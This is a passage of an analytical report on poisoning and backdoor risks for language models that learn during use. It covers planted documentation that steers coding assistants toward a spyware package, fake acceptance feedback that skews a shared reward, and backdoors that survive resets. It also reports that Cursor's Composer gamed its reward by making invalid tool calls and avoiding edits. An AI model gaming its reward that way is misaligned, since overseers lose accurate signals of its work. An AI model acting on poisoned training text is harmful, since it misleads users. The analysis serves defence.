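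No experiment in the table combines a large language model, an attacker with ordinary access and harm to other users. Most attackers who harmed other people could read weights, fill a large part of a batch or control training. The attacker in the conversation study could only send messages, and changed nobody else's model. Khattar and colleagues came closest to combining all three, because everyone who used their trained model would receive the poisoned weights, but their attacker supplied over a third of the prompts.

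### Which systems change their weights in use

Chat products store what they remember about their users mostly as text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the memory features in Claude and ChatGPT summarise conversations into a profile and insert it into the prompt when a new conversation starts, without changing the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that praise and criticism in a chat don't change the weights either, and calls this a good thing because bad actors could otherwise teach a model to be racist. The attacks in the table need a training step, so they do not apply to this kind of memory. An instruction planted in a stored profile can still mislead a model, but someone can read the profile and delete the instruction.

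Ordinary retraining changes the weights, but developers can filter the data and test the new version before anyone uses it. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with its own language models, releases a retrained model as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding agent into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs its tests before each release. Daily Dose of DS, a data-science site, dates the description to March 2026. The weights don't change between releases, so this is fast retraining rather than learning during a request. But the training data come from users, and the new weights go out to users in general.

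An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting the accepted and rejected suggestions for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Others can copy the approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents a modified open-source coding assistant that reports a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds, and feeds these reports into immediate updates. Commercial image recognition has moved in this direction too. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes MVTec's continual-learning feature for factories whose production conditions change.

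Several research methods go further and update a language model while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a gradient step after every 1,000 or so tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 steps. The steps change only the *MLP layers* (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release. The developers train the starting weights so that these later steps will help. With 3 billion parameters, the model ran 2.7 times faster on texts of 128,000 tokens than one that compares every token with all earlier ones. But it loses detail because it compresses what it reads. It found a hidden pass key in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99%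 for the slower model.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds similar learning to existing models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The method updates one matrix in selected MLP layers and restores it at the end of each document, so nothing leaks into the next. On a test of 64,000-token texts, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 74.3% to 78.7%.

In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train agents during a task. Every five steps, the system updates the agent's adapter using the agent's latest message, its latest observation or a summary of its progress. With this training, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 62.7% of software problems, up from 57.8%. Each task has its own adapter, which the system discards when the task ends.

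### Why a shared batch matters less than shared weights

The first image attacks relied on shared batch statistics, which a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, doesn't use. It normalises each token separately, and its attention layers combine information only from tokens in the same sequence, so a service can process many customers' requests together without one altering another's activations. Exceptions include models that route tokens to specialised subnetworks with limited capacity, where requests in a batch may compete for space. Tandon and colleagues also freeze the normalisation layers, because updating them made training unstable, so the scales and shifts that TENT adjusts would stay fixed.

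Shared weights are a different matter. Suppose a service takes one gradient step on texts t₁ to t_B from B customers and gives everyone the result. For another customer's question x and possible answer y, the one-step approximation used earlier gives

Δ log p(y|x) ≈ (η/B) Σ_i ∇log p(t_i) · ∇log p(y|x)

Each malicious text adds one term to the sum, which can change the answer to the question x even when x arrives hours later and in a different batch.

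This effect may be small when the service trains only on questions, since the adapted weights in the conversation attack had little effect on requests from other sessions. Training on examples with compliant openings weakened refusals more widely, so a shared model that learns from replies, or from text that looks like replies, would probably be more exposed than one that learns from questions alone.

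### One request

A hypothetical coding assistant trains an adapter on every message and file it reads. A malicious customer wants it to recommend a software package containing spyware. The customer can write to the assistant and publish documentation that other customers' assistants might open.

If the adapter lasts for one request, the malicious customer's messages affect only their own answer. The published documentation can also affect honest customers, because an assistant that opens it trains on it and may recommend the package in that answer. Separate adapters protect customers from one another's messages, but not from text their own assistants read. Resetting the adapter removes the change before the next request, but doesn't remove the package if the customer has already installed it.

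The attacks by Antonelli and colleagues carry over directly if customers can supply examples or reply openings, but attacks that need many updates, such as slow poisoning of a data stream, do not. A backdoor in the released weights survives every reset because each reset restores those weights.

It is unclear how the attacks would work on the long-text methods. Antonelli and colleagues trained adapters or whole models with ordinary gradient steps, whereas Tandon and colleagues prepared the starting weights for learning and updated only some layers. Both long-text papers measured language modelling and recall rather than refusals, so to test the attacks, an experimenter would first have to add one of these methods to a model with safety training.

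The method of Feng, Luo and colleagues offers an unusual option for rollback. Each chunk of text adds its own term to the changing matrix:

W_i = W_0 + η Σ_{j<i} V_jᵀ Z_j

Z_j holds the chunk's activations, and V_j holds the targets computed from its tokens. An operator could store each chunk's term and subtract a suspicious chunk's term from the weights. But later layers would have computed their terms from activations that the chunk had already altered, and its text would still influence the answer through attention. Restoring W_0 and rereading the document without that chunk would be safer.

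### One conversation

If the adapter lasts for a whole conversation, the malicious customer can use Feng and colleagues' gradual attack. Again, nobody else receives the changed weights. But an honest customer who opens the planted documentation early in a long conversation could now get worse advice until it ends.

The rule for choosing training text may make this easier. Hu and colleagues' method skips messages that the model predicts well and weights the rest in proportion to their perplexity. The threshold is about 20, so a message with a perplexity of 80 counts four times as much as one just above the threshold. This makes sense for learning specialised vocabulary, but it also gives an attacker's unusual text a high weight. In the conversation attack, the rule skipped at most 2% of the malicious messages for any model.

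Nobody has tested the attack on agents like those of Wang and colleagues, which can learn from what they observe. The version that trains on observations updates once every five steps, using only the latest observation. A malicious page that appears at a random step therefore has a 20% chance of entering the training text. If it appears at three steps chosen independently, the chance is 49%. Training on a summary of the whole task could let the same page influence several updates, but only if the model includes it in the summary.

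These agents can also go wrong without an attacker. When they get stuck and repeat themselves, they train on the repetition, which makes further repetition more likely. Wang and colleagues reduce the weight of a repeated phrase to 1/(1 + f), where f is the number of times it appeared in earlier training text, with a minimum of 0.05. This prevents much of the drift, but new phrases keep their full weight, so an attacker could evade the rule by varying the wording, as the gradual attack already does.

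An operator who notices a problem partway through a conversation can restore an earlier copy of the adapter. That may not be enough, because the conversation still contains replies that the altered model wrote. In the conversation study, such replies made the attack more successful even with the original weights. A full rollback would also remove everything in the conversation after the first suspicious update.

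### One account

An adapter that lasts for months could learn a customer's programming style and internal tools. It would also let a malicious customer spread an attack over many conversations, so that each one looks harmless. The immediate effect would still be on that customer's own account, but the text in an account often comes from more than one source. An intruder who controls an account for an hour could train its adapter, and changing the password afterwards would not undo the training.

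The risk is greater when an account belongs to a team. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, the startup Engram describes working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, whose products hold teams' documents, conversations and feedback. If the hypothetical assistant trained one adapter on such a workspace, a single malicious employee or outside document could affect every colleague. The team could at least inspect the same information if it were stored as text.

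The experiments covered here don't include a language-model adapter that keeps learning from one account for months, so it is partly guesswork to say which attacks would work. The attacks on continual learners are the nearest match in duration, but they were tested on image classifiers with clearly separated tasks. If the service uses replay to limit forgetting, the replay could also preserve a backdoor, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments on language models.

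A complete reset would remove the poison along with everything useful the adapter has learned. The operator needs saved copies to restore the adapter to a particular date. An adapter with 20 million weights at two bytes each takes up 40 megabytes, so 30 daily copies take 1.2 gigabytes per account, or 1.2 petabytes for a million accounts. The operator also has to know when the poisoning started, which is hard to establish if the attacker worked slowly.

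### All users

If all customers share one adapter, the malicious customer can affect the others without planting any documentation. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) makes the same distinction between a continually learning model, which changes over time but is the same for every user at any given moment, and test-time training, which can fit a separate model to each problem.

Hu and colleagues tested an online version of their method that updates one adapter after every 100 inputs. If those inputs came from different people, the result would be a shared model of this kind. As the model learned, more inputs fell below the perplexity threshold and were skipped, so it trained on only 1,514 of 5,000. Skipping inputs could increase an attacker's influence. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 inputs are malicious and all of them pass the threshold, while 30% of the other 4,750 do. The attacker then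 supplies 5% of the inputs but about 15% of the training texts, before counting the extra weight the method gives to high-perplexity texts.

Training on user reactions creates another opening. To explain how Tab learns, the Cursor developers give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with acceptance rate p then earns

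0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

on average, which is positive when p is above 25%. Suppose honest programmers accept the spyware package 10% of the time. The average reward is −0.15, and the model learns to stop suggesting it. If malicious accounts make up a share a of the people who see the suggestion, and always accept it, the rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9a. It passes 25% once a exceeds one-sixth.

One-sixth of Tab's total traffic would be tens of millions of requests a day, but one-sixth of the requests involving a rarely used programming library might be only a handful. Training on so few examples would have little effect on a large model, however, and the actual reward is more complicated. Composer's real-time training also needs large batches because user feedback is noisy. This attack is therefore a possibility to test rather than a known weakness in either product.

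Composer learned to exploit its own reward without an attacker. The developers at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, until the developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. They argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect than a simulation does. This is plausible when honest users complain, but a malicious user would report satisfaction with the bad result.

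The poisoned majority vote also applies to a shared model if the operator pools questions from many users and trains on them. The image attacks apply only in principle. Bad updates can accumulate and reach later users, but the pixel changes have no direct equivalent in text. The experiments with federated learning showed that averaging updates from separate devices doesn't remove the problem.

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, which should catch a general loss of skill. A backdoor or a bad recommendation for one obscure library could easily pass those tests. Once the operator finds the problem, it can simply restore an old version, which protects everyone at once. But at one release every five hours, a problem that goes unnoticed for a week affects more than 30 versions. The operator would lose a week of learning or have to repeat it without the malicious data. Some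 honest feedback from that week would also be suspect, because users were reacting to suggestions from a poisoned model.

### What each limit costs

Short-lived updates keep most of the benefit when the useful information is in the current text. Feng, Luo and colleagues improved long-text performance with a method that resets after every document. Wang and colleagues' agents also improved, even though they were reset after every task. In their household test, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 50.7% of the time without updates, 54.3% when it trained on summaries of its progress, and 49.3% when the same summaries were put in its prompt instead.

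That result is evidence against the view in *When Memories Get Good*, another LessWrong essay, that context and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one way of writing summaries. The essay also points out that weight updates during use tend to cause forgetting or stay too small to matter. An operator who can get similar results from text has a good security reason to prefer text over weight updates.

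Private adapters increase computing time. When Wang and colleagues ran 16 tasks at once, each with its own adapter, 140 tasks took 28.3 minutes instead of 14.6. Resetting the weights between documents can also slow training, which is partly why Tandon and colleagues left documents shorter than 8,000 tokens out of their first stage of training.

Other benefits depend on learning from many people or over a long time. In Hu and colleagues' online method, 20 questions from a customer with a private adapter would not be enough to trigger the first update. Pooled feedback let Cursor train a new Tab model that made 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate. Limiting each account's influence on the reward would make manipulation harder, but it would also slow learning from the few experts who use a rare library.

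Frequent resets would harm factories even more. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The model had to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on earlier ones, and storing all the old sensor data was impractical. Continual learning reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Resetting the model after each configuration would erase what it was meant to retain. Keeping saved versions of the model and a small clean test set for each configuration would cost far less. The people who supply the data are also easier to identify than the users of a public chatbot.

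A service can also use different scopes for different kinds of learning. The coding assistant could keep a private adapter for each task, then add selected lessons to the shared model after a delay. During the delay, the operator could screen the text, limit how much any one account contributes and test the new version on tasks that customers can't see. Customers would wait longer for the shared model to improve, but each would still benefit from what the assistant learns during their own task.
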